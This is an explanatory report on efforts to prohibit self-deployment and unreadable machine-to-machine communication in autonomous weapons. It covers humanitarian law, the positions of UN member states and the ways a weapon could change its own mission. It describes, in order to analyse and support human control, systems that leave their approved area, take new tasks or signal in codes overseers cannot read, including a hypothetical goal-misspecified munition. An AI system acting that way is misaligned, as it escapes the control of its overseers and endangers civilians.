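# Prohibiting self-deployment and machine-to-machine communication in autonomous weapons

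## Autonomous weapons and what human control means

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades. Newer ones fly further, and some can coordinate with one another. Some states want international rules against two things that such weapons might do. One is self-deployment, in which a weapon launches itself, moves to a new area or takes on a new task without new authorisation from a person. (If the weapon was already in use, "redeployment" is the better word.) The other is machine-to-machine communication in languages that people neither wrote nor can read, where weapons or their computers send each other messages with no person in between. Both concern human control, meaning people's ability to understand, limit, redirect and stop a weapon's use of force.

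States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) acknowledges, but most proposals describe the same mechanism. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how sensors measure something in the environment, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and software or a simple fuse compares the measurement with a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. A match triggers the strike. Landmines are a crude example. Other examples are the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that circle an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target. The mechanism does not require artificial intelligence, though AI can widen what the weapon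 can recognise.

A weapon whose operator entered the target profile beforehand counts as autonomous. States provisionally accepted this in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft of possible rules by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. A drone whose pilot picks every target from a screen does not count, even if it flies itself. Some states would also exclude older missile defences, because their algorithms follow fixed rules and have caused no legal controversy.

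### One mission, from planning to end

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars with loitering munitions that home in on radar signals.

People make most of the decisions during planning. The commander and staff choose the objective and the weapon, and consider whether another weapon would put fewer civilians at risk. They also set the mission limits, which are the target profile (the emissions of one type of radar), the area the munitions may search, how long they may search it and how many strikes they may make. The staff must also find out what else in the area might match the profile, and who lives near the radars.

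Activation is the human act that starts the autonomous operation. It need not happen at take-off. If an operator steers the munition for the first fifty kilometres and then switches it to autonomous attack, the switch is the activation, because from then on the weapon does not need a person to select and engage targets. At activation, the commander approves a whole class of possible strikes. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the user does not know the specific target at this moment, or when and where the force will land.

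During the search, the munition flies its pattern and compares signals with the profile without anyone having to decide anything. An operator may be watching, however. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. If they see that the situation has changed, they have to decide whether to call off the attack.

When a radar's signal matches the target profile, the munition dives at it, although no person chose that radar over another nearby. A supervisor who has a few seconds to object and doesn't has decided not to intervene, which requires much less knowledge than deciding to strike.

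The mission ends when the munition has struck or its time has run out. A person can end it earlier if the radio link holds. Without a link, ending the mission depends on a mechanism that people built in and set beforehand. The ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if their users cannot switch them off in time, with self-deactivation as a backup. After the mission, a person decides whether to send out anything else, and any new area or task goes back to the planning stage, a step that self-deployment skips.

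### Why the law needs a place and a time

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people and states rather than on machines. Three of its rules govern almost every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

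Distinction, proportionality and precautions are hard to apply without knowing roughly where and when the force will fall. Under distinction, a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective during that use and a civilian object again afterwards. The status of tanks and warships is more stable, because their military character does not depend on how they are being used at the time. Proportionality, however, still depends on the circumstances of the attack, even for stable targets. Destroying a radar beside a block of flats may be disproportionate when destroying the same radar on an empty ridge would not be, and the advantage of destroying it in either place may vanish once the air raid it threatened is over. Precautions depend on fresh information. In the ICRC's view, instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, because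 the duty to cancel continues while the attack is under way.

When activating an autonomous weapon, the user must therefore judge every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any moment of its operation, allowing for changes that a reasonable person could foresee. This judgement applies only to that area and period. The ICRC argues that people can make it only under strict limits, and that the risk of it becoming outdated grows with the size of the area, the length of the mission and the pace of change on the ground.

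An autonomous weapon that strikes outside the area people assessed may still hit a valid target, such as an enemy warship twenty miles further on, but no person has assessed that strike. This is true on either side of a dispute among lawyers about when an "attack" with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC places the start at activation, because that is the last point at which a person is certain to be involved. On this view, a weapon that has moved on is carrying out an attack that people assessed for somewhere else. If the attack begins only when a target triggers the sensor, perhaps nobody is watching at that moment.

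### Route, target, mission and message

Arguments about self-deployment and machine communication often run together four things that the radar-hunting munition can keep apart.

If the munition meets a storm and flies around it while staying inside its area, its route is autonomous. Airliners and delivery drones do something similar, and the ICRC states explicitly that autonomy in navigation does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

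If two radars inside the area are transmitting and both match the profile, and the munition attacks the nearer one, it has chosen its target autonomously. This choice makes the munition an autonomous weapon and raises all the legal difficulties above, but the munition has stayed within what a person approved.

If the munition finds no radars and searches the neighbouring valley or attacks lorries instead, it has changed its mission, which is self-deployment. The test is whether a person approved the place, period, target type and scale of force. The distance travelled doesn't matter, so moving one kilometre outside the approved area is self-deployment even though patrolling three hundred kilometres within it is not. A ship's defensive gun that fires at a missile isn't deploying itself either, if someone switched it on for that purpose.

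Finally, the munition may transmit "radar destroyed" to a second munition, which then skips that radar. This message between machines does not change the mission, and if engineers wrote the code, they can look up what each signal means. Encryption does not prevent this, because the owner holds the key. The worry is about learned protocols, which are codes that machines develop during training and whose meanings no person specified.

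Self-deployment and machine-to-machine communication can combine. In the worst combination for human control, one munition sends a signal that no person can interpret, and another leaves its approved area as a result. Each can also occur without the other. A lone weapon with no radio could redeploy itself, and a swarm (a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate among themselves) could exchange unreadable messages without leaving its approved area.

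Machine-to-machine interaction is broader than communication, because systems can react to each other without exchanging messages. Two opposing weapons might each respond to the other's movements, for example, and a ban on messages would not prevent this. In their submissions for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres, several states listed such interaction among the factors that could make a conflict escalate unpredictably.

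### Six elements of human control

States use various phrases for the human role, such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment", and disagree about how much each requires. Some reject a single standard, and Türkiye has told the United Nations that control need not mean constant direct control in every phase. Paragraph 13 of the Secretary-General's report is still a useful checklist of the elements of human control that states considered necessary, but it summarises their submissions and has no legal force.

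The left-hand column below gives the six elements. The other two columns are not in the report; they follow from the definitions above.

| What people keep | If the weapon deploys itself | If people cannot read the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law | People studied the old place or task, not the new one | People cannot see what one weapon passed to another |
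| The ability to exercise the judgement that humanitarian law requires | Nobody has weighed strikes in the new setting | People judge with less to go on |
| The ability to limit types of tasks and targets | A new task overrides the limit; a move alone does not | A message could carry a new task or target unnoticed |
| The ability to limit duration, area and scale | A move or a longer stay overrides the limit | The limit holds if no message can alter it |
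| The ability to redefine or modify the objective or mission | The weapon now does this as well | People may not know which task the weapons are pursuing |
| The ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon | It survives while a link works, but someone has to notice the change | It survives, though operators get less warning |

Self-deployment damages human control more directly than machine-to-machine communication does. It removes human judgement about the new setting and, by definition, breaks at least one of the limits. The main problem concerns the fifth element, because people may well still be able to change the mission, but the weapon can now change it too. Some proposals in the Secretary-General's report address this directly by requiring human approval for any change in mission parameters such as duration, area or scale.

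Self-deployment also undoes protections that don't depend on the weapon's software. Boulanin and colleagues sort control measures into three kinds: limits on how the weapon operates, control of the environment (using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out), and human supervision with the power to intervene. Fencing off an area protects civilians only while the weapon stays inside it. Once the weapon leaves, their protection depends entirely on human supervision.

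Unreadable messages cause harm less directly, and the extent of the harm is less certain. They reduce what people know, which leads to the other losses. The extent depends mainly on whether people can predict what the weapons will do without reading the messages. Engineers might give each munition a fixed boundary that no incoming message can change, which would largely preserve the fourth element even if nobody could read the messages. But people could not tell from the boundary why the munitions chose a particular target inside it.

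The ICRC takes a harder line on this second problem. It says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is like firing blind. It adds that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour (patterns that arise from the group without being programmed into any member), which users could predict only as probabilities tied to the conditions they had anticipated. The ICRC doubts that a commander could foresee the effects of such a swarm well enough to limit them as the law requires. This is a legal argument, not a test result, and it would apply even if the swarm's messages were perfectly legible, because readable messages help people to understand a group of weapons but do not guarantee that anyone can predict it.

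### The treaty and the two tiers

The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It works through separate protocols, whose subjects include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A protocol on autonomous weapons would be added to these. The treaty's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains.

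In 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts to work on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group's job was to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding. The group adopted a set of elements in early September 2026, and a review conference that November gave it two more years.

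Much of the discussion follows a "two-tier approach". The first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use in accordance with international law. The second regulates the rest, for instance by limiting their targets, duration and area of use. Many states told the United Nations that they support this structure, but this does not settle what belongs in each tier. The ICRC, for example, would put all autonomous weapons that directly target people in the first tier.

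In the December 2025 draft, the rule closest to self-deployment was a regulation rather than a prohibition. Under it, states "should" ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during operation. The draft had no rule on communication between machines. The closest the talks came was probably more general language about whether people can understand and trace what a weapon does. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final September text dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text kept the requirement of human control and judgement.

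## What states fear, and where they disagree

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons, and the UN published the replies in July 2024. Some positions may have changed since, because the replies predate the drafting rounds of 2025 and 2026. But governments gave reasons for their demands, and those reasons show how they think each capability would affect human control.

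In their replies, states tend to object to a weapon that switches itself on or gives itself a new objective. These are parts of self-deployment, and a new place or task would follow from them. Fears about machine languages are much harder to find. The closest passages are about machines that react to each other or software that people cannot explain.

### Weapons that change their own mission

Egypt called the risks of a weapon that "can activate itself", and then select targets and kill without direct human control, "simply unacceptable". The Philippines wanted people to be able to constrain a weapon's "function to self-initiate". Ireland's acute concerns included weapons that can switch to lethal mode without human intervention. A drone that arms itself after being sent out only to observe would have taken on a new task, even if it never left its patrol area.

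Other governments had in mind a weapon that departs from its instructions after a person has properly activated it. Eight of them described this case in 2024.

| State | What the weapon must not do without a person | How the state would treat this |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Change its task, assignment or goal, or the rules of engagement it was given | Candidate for a ban |
| Norway | Set its own objectives, or modify its programme or mission framework | Already unlawful; wants an explicit ban |
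| Finland | Much the same as Norway | Ban |
| Germany | The same, in a weapon that also allows no further human intervention | Ban |
| France | Make a substantial change to the parameters of its mission | Condition of sufficient human control |
| Luxembourg | Decide on mission parameters, or on where and how long the mission runs | Measure to secure human control |
| Mexico | Change the parameters of its mission | Condition of meaningful human control |
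| Pakistan | Change its targeting parameters | Restriction on weapons that stay legal |

In 2024, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Bulgaria, Denmark and Italy signed a joint working paper. According to Norway's summary, the paper treats weapons that set their own objectives, or modify their mission framework without human validation, as "operating completely outside human control".

The differences in wording would change how some cases are decided. France, Norway and Finland ask for human approval of "substantial" changes, so a munition that strays one kilometre over its boundary might not need approval, whereas Mexico's wording would seem to require it. Germany's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon combines several features, including that people cannot intervene. Its ban would therefore not cover a weapon that moved itself to the next valley but still obeyed a recall order. That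 weapon would fall under the regulations Germany wants for other weapons, in which a human chain of command keeps each one within set limits of area and time. The Dutch mention of rules of engagement (the instructions on when a force may open fire) covers a weapon that stays in its area and hunts the same targets but relaxes its own conditions for firing. Wording that mentions only areas and targets can miss this case.

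Several governments connected such changes with machine learning. Luxembourg considered the ability to adapt, which AI makes possible, a key factor in characterising these weapons. Japan wanted people to monitor capabilities that a system updates through self-learning, and Austria wanted them to keep reassessing any change in how a weapon functions, including after it enters use. China has described systems that evolve. In its 2024 reply, it recalled that it had proposed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It would ban these weapons by treaty, as states did with blinding lasers, and permit others subject to measures that reduce the risks.

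### Machines that react to one another

Austria's reply included the chair's summary of the April 2024 Vienna conference, which Austria hosted and 144 states attended. The summary lists machine-to-machine interaction as a cause of escalation, and twenty governments, including Austria, associated themselves with it. In their own replies, Serbia says it fears swarms, and Singapore names emergent AI behaviour as a concern.

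None of these worries depends on whether people can read the machines' messages, so support for a rule on unreadable messages has to come from broader demands.

A group of 16 states, most of them Latin American, has proposed a draft protocol that would ban weapons whose operation people cannot predict, explain, anticipate, understand or trace. It would also limit how complex a weapon's data processing can be, so that people can still understand the weapon. Egypt wanted people to be able to revise and explain all military software that uses AI throughout the software's life.

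Taken literally, both proposals would cover a learned protocol, since people cannot explain or trace a message they cannot interpret. They would also cover much ordinary machine learning, such as an image classifier whose inner workings its engineers do not fully understand. A government that supports explainability may never have considered machine languages, so we can infer little about its view of them from that support.

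### The case that existing law is enough

Russia saw no convincing grounds for new limits on autonomous weapons and considered even a discussion of "rules of conduct" premature. It argued that automation allows existing systems to strike accurately enough to comply with humanitarian law. It also proposed a definition that excludes ammunition, which seems to leave out loitering munitions.

Israel told the United Nations that existing law is sufficient. In its view, control and predictability can help an army follow humanitarian law, but they are not themselves rules of that law, and basing prohibitions on them would cause legal and practical problems. South Korea said that compliance does not necessarily require a degree of human involvement, and that whether it does depends on the case. India stressed that new technology could improve compliance. Canada was open to a treaty but found it unclear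 which gaps one would fill.

The United States' standard is human judgement rather than human control. The difference matters here because a person can exercise judgement before launch without being able to steer the weapon afterwards.

Russia called human control an important limitation. Its suggested methods include making systems more reliable, limiting target types and the time, area and scale of use, and intervening promptly. These are close to what the governments in the table want, but Russia would let each state choose its specific forms of control. Much of the dispute over self-deployment is therefore about whether states should answer to each other for limits that most of them say they would set anyway.

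Sorting governments into supporters and opponents of a treaty can hide differences among them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots lists Argentina as a supporter of a legally binding instrument in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), but Argentina's own submission adds that no measure should limit a state's right to develop or use autonomous technologies. Governments also disagree over the venue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. Some would keep the subject within the CCW, while others would take it to a body such as the General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision.

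Governments that want new rules broadly argue that a weapon is harder to predict if it can change its mission or coordinate through messages nobody can read. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge whether its strikes will be lawful. These governments also fear that people may be unable to stop the weapon if it goes wrong, and that perhaps nobody will be held responsible for the result. If two forces with such weapons face each other, errors could start or widen a war. Existing law and good engineering address some of these worries much better than others.

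### Predicting the weapon

The Netherlands called weapons that can change their own task or goal "inherently unpredictable". Before activation, a commander's staff use a weapon's mission limits and test results to estimate what it might hit. If the weapon can pick another valley or type of target, they have to consider every one it might pick, and the tests will have covered only some of them. Messages between weapons that people can't read make the estimate harder, because what each weapon does may depend on what the others send it.

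Canada noted that armed forces already have to anticipate, reasonably and objectively, what a conventional weapon will do, and that they use various methods to reduce the uncertainty. It would accept autonomy if the remaining unpredictability were low enough and users could manage the risk in a similar way to how they manage it with conventional weapons. Russia pointed to reliability and fault tolerance.

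These are good answers to the risk of malfunction. They are weaker when the weapon works as intended, because a weapon designed to choose its own next area can surprise its commander without malfunctioning. A legal review may not resolve this problem beforehand. New Zealand raised doubts about how reliably reviewers could assess what an autonomous weapon might do on any given occasion.

Giving the weapon a fixed boundary and a fixed task would restore much of the predictability, but it could then no longer redeploy itself. Good engineering would therefore include the same restriction that other governments want the law to require.

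The engineering answer is more convincing when the concern is unreadable messages. Testers can run a group of weapons many times and record what it does without interpreting the messages its members send. Whether the group will behave the same way in a battle depends on how closely the battle resembles the tests, and an enemy will try to make it different.

### Judging whether a strike is lawful

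Israel objected to debates that focus on what a weapon can do and ignore the circumstances in which people would use it. This is a fair point about most weapons, since an army can use the same missile lawfully or unlawfully. But it supports prohibiting self-deployment, because a weapon that deploys itself no longer operates in the circumstances that a person assessed.

Israel also said that international law contains no requirement of human control. The ICRC partly agrees. It told the United Nations that the law requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage of its use. On that view, a commander may let a munition search alone for an hour if the commander has limited what it can do in that time. The Group of Governmental Experts agreed in 2023 that "control" is needed to uphold compliance with humanitarian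 law, but left out the word "human", so Israel and the ICRC can both accept the wording.

Under South Korea's position that the need for human involvement depends on the case, some self-deployment could be lawful. For example, a weapon that searches for warships might move from one stretch of empty ocean to another, both far from civilian shipping. A person who assessed the first stretch would probably have reached the same conclusion about the second. Such cases are much harder to think of on land, where a depot may be only a kilometre from a village.

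New Zealand doubted that the weapon could make the new assessment of proportionality itself. It described proportionality as a judgement that draws on operational experience, law and ethics and is difficult to break down into instructions a programmer could write. China warned against blanket bans but also saw considerable uncertainty over whether existing law is adequate, given doubts about whether these weapons can discriminate and make proportionate decisions in battle. The argument that existing law suffices therefore holds in some narrow cases. In other cases, it depends on a machine that can do what lawyers and officers now do, and the governments that rely on existing law have not shown that such a machine exists.

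### Stopping the weapon

According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an operator can step in only if they understand the situation and have enough time and a working means of doing so, such as a radio link or physical controls. Even then, people who supervise machines may trust them too readily.

Self-deployment can leave the operator without the warning, radio link or time needed to stop an attack. The staff are watching the area they approved, and a weapon that flies beyond it may go out of radio range. If it attacks somewhere unexpected, the operator loses time working out what is happening before deciding whether to stop it. If weapons exchange messages that humans can't read, the operator keeps the radio link but gets less warning.

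Luxembourg wanted a "kill switch" for a weapon that acts against its operator's will. The switch helps only if someone notices the problem and the signal reaches the weapon. Germany added self-destruction and self-deactivation, which work without a communications link. Finland accepted that a weapon need not always be connected to people if they have given it a specific and limited mission and it otherwise complies with humanitarian law. A government can therefore support new rules and still accept weapons that fly out of contact. These governments resist a weapon that is out of contact and can also rewrite its own limits.

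Russia says the control loop should allow "a human operator or an upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or to deactivate it. If the upper-level system is software, one machine is supervising another. This could help enforce limits that people have chosen. For example, a computer that checks a drone's position many times a second would probably notice a border crossing sooner than a tired operator would, and could then switch the drone off. But Russia's wording would also allow a computer to give the drone a different mission without human approval.

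Costa Rica warned that hackers could manipulate a weapon's programmed functions and targets. An intruder who gained control of a weapon's communication link could send it to a new area even if its makers had given it no ability to choose one. A ban on self-deployment would not replace authentication, an engineering remedy that checks whether an order comes from someone entitled to give it.

### Who answers for the result

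Guatemala argued that a weapon cannot bear criminal responsibility, so a lethal system that no human controls would leave nobody to hold responsible. Fiji argued more narrowly that operators do not directly control when, where or against whom an autonomous weapon uses force.

Existing law offers a strong answer in this case. The Netherlands explained that a state can be responsible for unlawful acts involving such weapons. People or companies involved in the weapon's life cycle may face civil claims or prosecution, chiefly in national courts. Canada said that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine. If a state's weapon crossed into a village and killed civilians, the state could not excuse itself by blaming the software.

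Individual guilt is harder to establish because criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, and a commander might truthfully say that she approved one area and knew nothing about the other. Moldova feared that autonomous weapons could in this way protect commanders from war crimes charges they might otherwise face.

Responsibility depends largely on what the commander knew at activation. If she knew that the weapon could redeploy itself and activated it anyway, she accepted the risk, and a court would have a human decision to examine. If the weapon acquired the ability through learning and nobody noticed, there may be no such decision. Austria would require people who authorise force to be able to predict and explain its foreseeable effects, so commanders would have to find out what the weapon can do before activating it.

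If weapons exchange messages that people cannot read, investigators might establish which weapon fired and who activated it, but not what information it had received from another weapon a moment earlier. The state would still be responsible, but it would be less clear whether the fault lay with the commander, the manufacturer or an enemy who had interfered with the system.

### Escalation between opposing forces

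Suppose two hostile states patrol opposite sides of a strait with armed drones. One state's drone follows a ship past the limit its commanders set. The other state's drone classifies the approach as an attack and fires, and nearby drones respond to the shot. All this could happen before an officer on either side understood the first drone's movement. Each government would then assume the other had ordered a hostile act.

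Pakistan argued to the United Nations that weapons acting at machine speed shorten the time for decisions and so remove the chance to calm a crisis. Self-deployment would add a trigger for such a crisis, because a weapon approaching on its own can look exactly like one that a government sent. Unreadable messages between weapons matter more once fighting has started, because a government that cannot tell what its own weapons are coordinating will find it hard to explain their behaviour to the other side or convince it that they will stop.

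The argument that existing law is enough is weakest on escalation. Humanitarian law governs how people fight, and it does little to prevent a crisis from becoming a war. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, but that does not help an officer who has seconds to tell a navigation error from an attack. A state can keep its weapons away from borders or require a person to approve any return fire without a treaty. However, it cannot test its weapons against an opponent's software, because the opponent keeps the software secret and may change it. The case for agreement between states is therefore stronger on escalation than on most of the other worries.

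The evidence for this fear is also the thinnest. Pakistan pointed to regions with a history of accidental launches. Those accidents show that grave errors happen in tense places, but not that autonomous weapons would provoke one another. Some governments counted the reduced danger to a state's own troops as a benefit, while others feared that it would make leaders readier to use force. Both could be right, because a government that loses a drone instead of a crew may feel less pressure to retaliate, but it may also send drones where it would never have risked a crew. The scenario in the strait is plausible but remains conjecture, and nobody can estimate its probability from arguments like these.

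Autonomy could do the most harm when combined with nuclear weapons. Kiribati, where 33 nuclear tests took place between 1957 and 1962, demanded that nuclear-armed states never put autonomous systems in charge of their nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* raises the same concern. It also calls for strict regulation of automated battlefield command systems, which the association considers a significant risk to strategic stability.

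Automated command could combine the two fears even without a learned protocol. A command computer might send a drone new coordinates in a format that engineers wrote and can read. The drone would then fly there and search for targets, though no person had approved the new area.

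## How a weapon could redeploy itself

A command computer could change a drone's mission without a person's involvement by sending it to an unapproved area. The drone's own software, or the container that stores and launches it, could also change the mission. A weapon might launch without an order, leave the area a person approved, take on a new task inside that area, or return to service after recharging or rearming.

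Armed forces also use "self-deployment" in a harmless sense. The US Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, has asked companies for a drone with an 8,000-nautical-mile "self-deployment range", according to Jamison's *DIU Issues Solicitation for Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026). This means the aircraft can fly itself to a distant war instead of travelling in a transport plane, though people still order the flight.

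| Case | What sets it off | Software that decides | Human decision it skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching without an order | A sensor alarm, a set time, or silence from headquarters | Launch controller | Whether to start an attack at all |
| Leaving the approved area | An empty search area, a target that crosses the boundary, or a wrong position reading | Navigation and route planner | Whether strikes in the new place would be lawful |
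| Taking a new task | A missing target, or something new in view | Target-ranking or mission-planning software | Whether this kind of target is worth attacking, and with how much force |
| Returning to service | A full battery or a reloaded launcher | Software that runs the container or base | Whether the mission should continue |

### Launching without an order

Navies have long had weapons that wait for a target and then fire without human approval. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a think-tank paper by the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, explains that CAPTOR's sonar listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. The capsule was designed to release the torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine.

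The US Navy has ordered more of a similar mine, Hammerhead, adding $230 million to the contract for work running to late 2028, according to Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 吳 reports in *水下也要不對稱 美海軍將加速「錘頭鯊」反潛水雷生產* that a submarine can control Hammerhead on the seabed through the mine's communications module.

A mine that releases its torpedo at the place and within the period a person approved has not deployed itself. But if it stays armed after that period ends, it is operating without authorisation, even though it hasn't moved.

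Whether a sentry gun needs an order to fire can depend on a setting. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that its manufacturer originally designed to detect people, warn them and fire without human help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password before the gun can fire. The company said that all its customers used this mode, but the turret kept an unsupervised mode.

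Drones in containers could also wait near a target before launching. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in containers on lorries (Geekweek, *Amerykanie chcą atakować rojami dronów, ukrytych w cywilnych kontenerach*). The attack shows that an army can place weapons near a target and launch them later, but it is not evidence that the drones chose when to launch. The South Korean newspaper 경향신문 reports in *‘벌집’서 무인기 동시다발 출격…이상한 이륙 장치 만드는 이유는?* that the Defense Innovation Unit wants to develop a container system in which two soldiers would press a start button to launch dozens or hundreds of drones. The US Air Force is looking for swarms of AI-controlled drones to protect its bases, according to *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security* (Peck, 2026).

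No well-documented public case shows an armed drone launching itself without any human order, so self-launch remains conjecture. It would probably take little engineering, mostly connecting an alarm to a launcher. A flock of birds might then set off the alarm and launch the drone. A badly written launch rule could be worse. If engineers program the controller to launch when it loses contact with headquarters, in case an enemy has destroyed the headquarters, a broken antenna could trigger a launch and start a battle.

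### Leaving the approved area

Loitering munitions have some of the greatest freedom to move of any weapons already in service. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen identified four operational models, all Israeli, that could find and attack targets without human help after launch. People set the area, the loitering time and the types of target beforehand. The oldest of the four, the Harpy, flies to its area using GPS or a programmed route and only then switches on the seeker that looks for radars. Operators also give the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile a search area rather than a specific target, and it looks there for armoured vehicles.

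These weapons are in service, and their makers built them to stay inside the areas people set. No fielded weapon is known to decide for itself which area to search next.

Leaving the assigned area by mistake is more plausible with present technology. An enemy can broadcast false satellite signals (spoofing) so that a munition calculates its position as ten kilometres west of where it is. The munition would then fly its search pattern over villages outside its assigned area, while its own records would show that it never crossed the boundary.

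Mobility matters even when nothing malfunctions. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, points out that the operator of a fixed air-defence gun knows roughly where it will use force. An operator beside the gun can also see when the surroundings change. When a drone has been flying alone for an hour, its operator does not know even roughly where it will use force and cannot see when its surroundings change.

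Crewless vessels can travel for much longer. The Q-RECON 24, a German crewless boat, has a range of up to 3,000 nautical miles, according to OKDIARIO's *A crewless boat launches a drone from a sealed box*. *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy launched a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, an uncrewed submersible, in September 2026. Launching a torpedo doesn't require software that can choose the vessel's patrol area. But if a navy combined the two, its officers might learn too late that the vessel had changed its patrol area, because radio works poorly under water.

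### Taking a new task

If a loitering munition cannot find its priority target, it may move on to a secondary one under rules that people programmed before launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe this as part of how the Israeli models work. This is pre-authorised retasking rather than self-deployment, because the commander can consider both types of target before activating the munition.

Suppose that engineers give a munition the goal of keeping as many radars as possible off the air, and let its software work out how. The software calculates that one electrical substation supplies six radars, so the munition destroys the substation, which also supplies a hospital. Every component works correctly, but the engineers left out a condition that any officer would have taken for granted, so the munition takes on a task that nobody foresaw. This example is conjecture, but goals that omit something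 obvious are a familiar problem in software.

A human instruction does not settle which of these has happened. The useful test is whether the person could have named the alternative task and its likely targets at activation, and judged strikes on them. A commander can assess an instruction such as "If you find no radars, attack missile launchers in the same area before noon", but "Attack whatever is most valuable" is too vague to assess, even if a senior officer gives it.

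Having the operator set a weapon's rules and limits afresh for each mission can help, because it makes the operator think about that particular mission. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons require this, while others offer several programmed modes. A programmed mode is quicker to use, but it might include secondary targets that made sense only on the mission it was first written for.

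### Going out again

Groups of drones generally need people to recover, recharge or refuel, and restart them, according to a notice from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, quoted in 45eNord.ca's *Des essaims de drones emballés dans des conteneurs sans prétention* (2026). DARPA treats this as a limitation and wants containers that would do the work automatically and keep up to 500 drones operating for several days.

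Recharging a drone is harmless in itself, but the person who changes the battery also has a chance to ask whether the drone should go out again. Automating this task would remove that chance unless designers deliberately kept it.

DARPA's container does not yet exist. The agency is asking companies what is possible, and nobody has demonstrated a container holding 500 drones, according to 24 Канал's *До 500 дронів в одному контейнері*. Geekweek reports that a Chinese container system already on sale can launch, recover and recharge thousands of small quadcopters at the press of one button.

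The closest military test took place in April 2026 during a naval exercise in the Baltic. A box on a moving Q-RECON 24 launched a drone, caught it again and recharged it. The founder of CiS, the German company that makes the box, said this happened "without any operator intervention", but OKDIARIO notes that his claim still lacks independent confirmation. SlashGear's *New Tech Lets Drones Launch And Land From Crewless Boats* says the box is only for reconnaissance drones. On the maker's account, the test therefore showed repeated flights by unarmed drones. Automatic rearming would be a further step, and none of these projects has publicly demonstrated it.

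A commander could pre-authorise several flights at once, for example six in the next 24 hours over the same area. The container might then keep following the mission file after the reason for it has gone. If a ceasefire begins at midnight while the enemy is jamming the container's radio, an armed drone might finish charging twenty minutes later and take off again.

### How approval goes stale

A drone that flies at 100 km/h can reach any point within 50 km in half an hour. That is an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, roughly three times the size of Luxembourg. In an hour the drone can reach any point within 100 km, an area of about 31,400 square kilometres, slightly larger than Belgium. Doubling the flight time quadruples the area because the area depends on the radius squared.

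If the commander confines the drone to a circle with a radius of 5 km, it can operate over about 79 square kilometres, however long it stays in the air. Without that limit, it could reach an area 100 times as large in half an hour and 400 times as large in an hour.

These figures measure the area the drone could reach, not the area it could search. They assume a straight flight with no wind and no need to return. If the weapon is unconfined and can choose its destination, a commander has to consider this whole area, because a strike could happen anywhere in it.

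At 100 people per square kilometre, roughly the average for the European Union, the small circle would contain about 7,900 people, the half-hour area 785,000 and the one-hour area more than three million. Most of them would be in no danger from a single munition, but the commander can't tell which of them might be near the target.

An average also gives very little information about a particular strike, because the munition could find its target beside a market even if nine-tenths of the 7,850 square kilometres were empty. In the small circle, staff can find the villages, the school and the road that farmers use in the morning, and may have chosen the area because it has few such places. Across the larger area, they would have to rely much more on census figures and old maps.

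The staff's information also goes out of date. If their surveillance aircraft can check ten square kilometres a minute, they could cover the small circle in about eight minutes and then start again, so their information would never be much older than that. Covering the half-hour area would take about 13 hours, and the drone would have finished its flight long before then.

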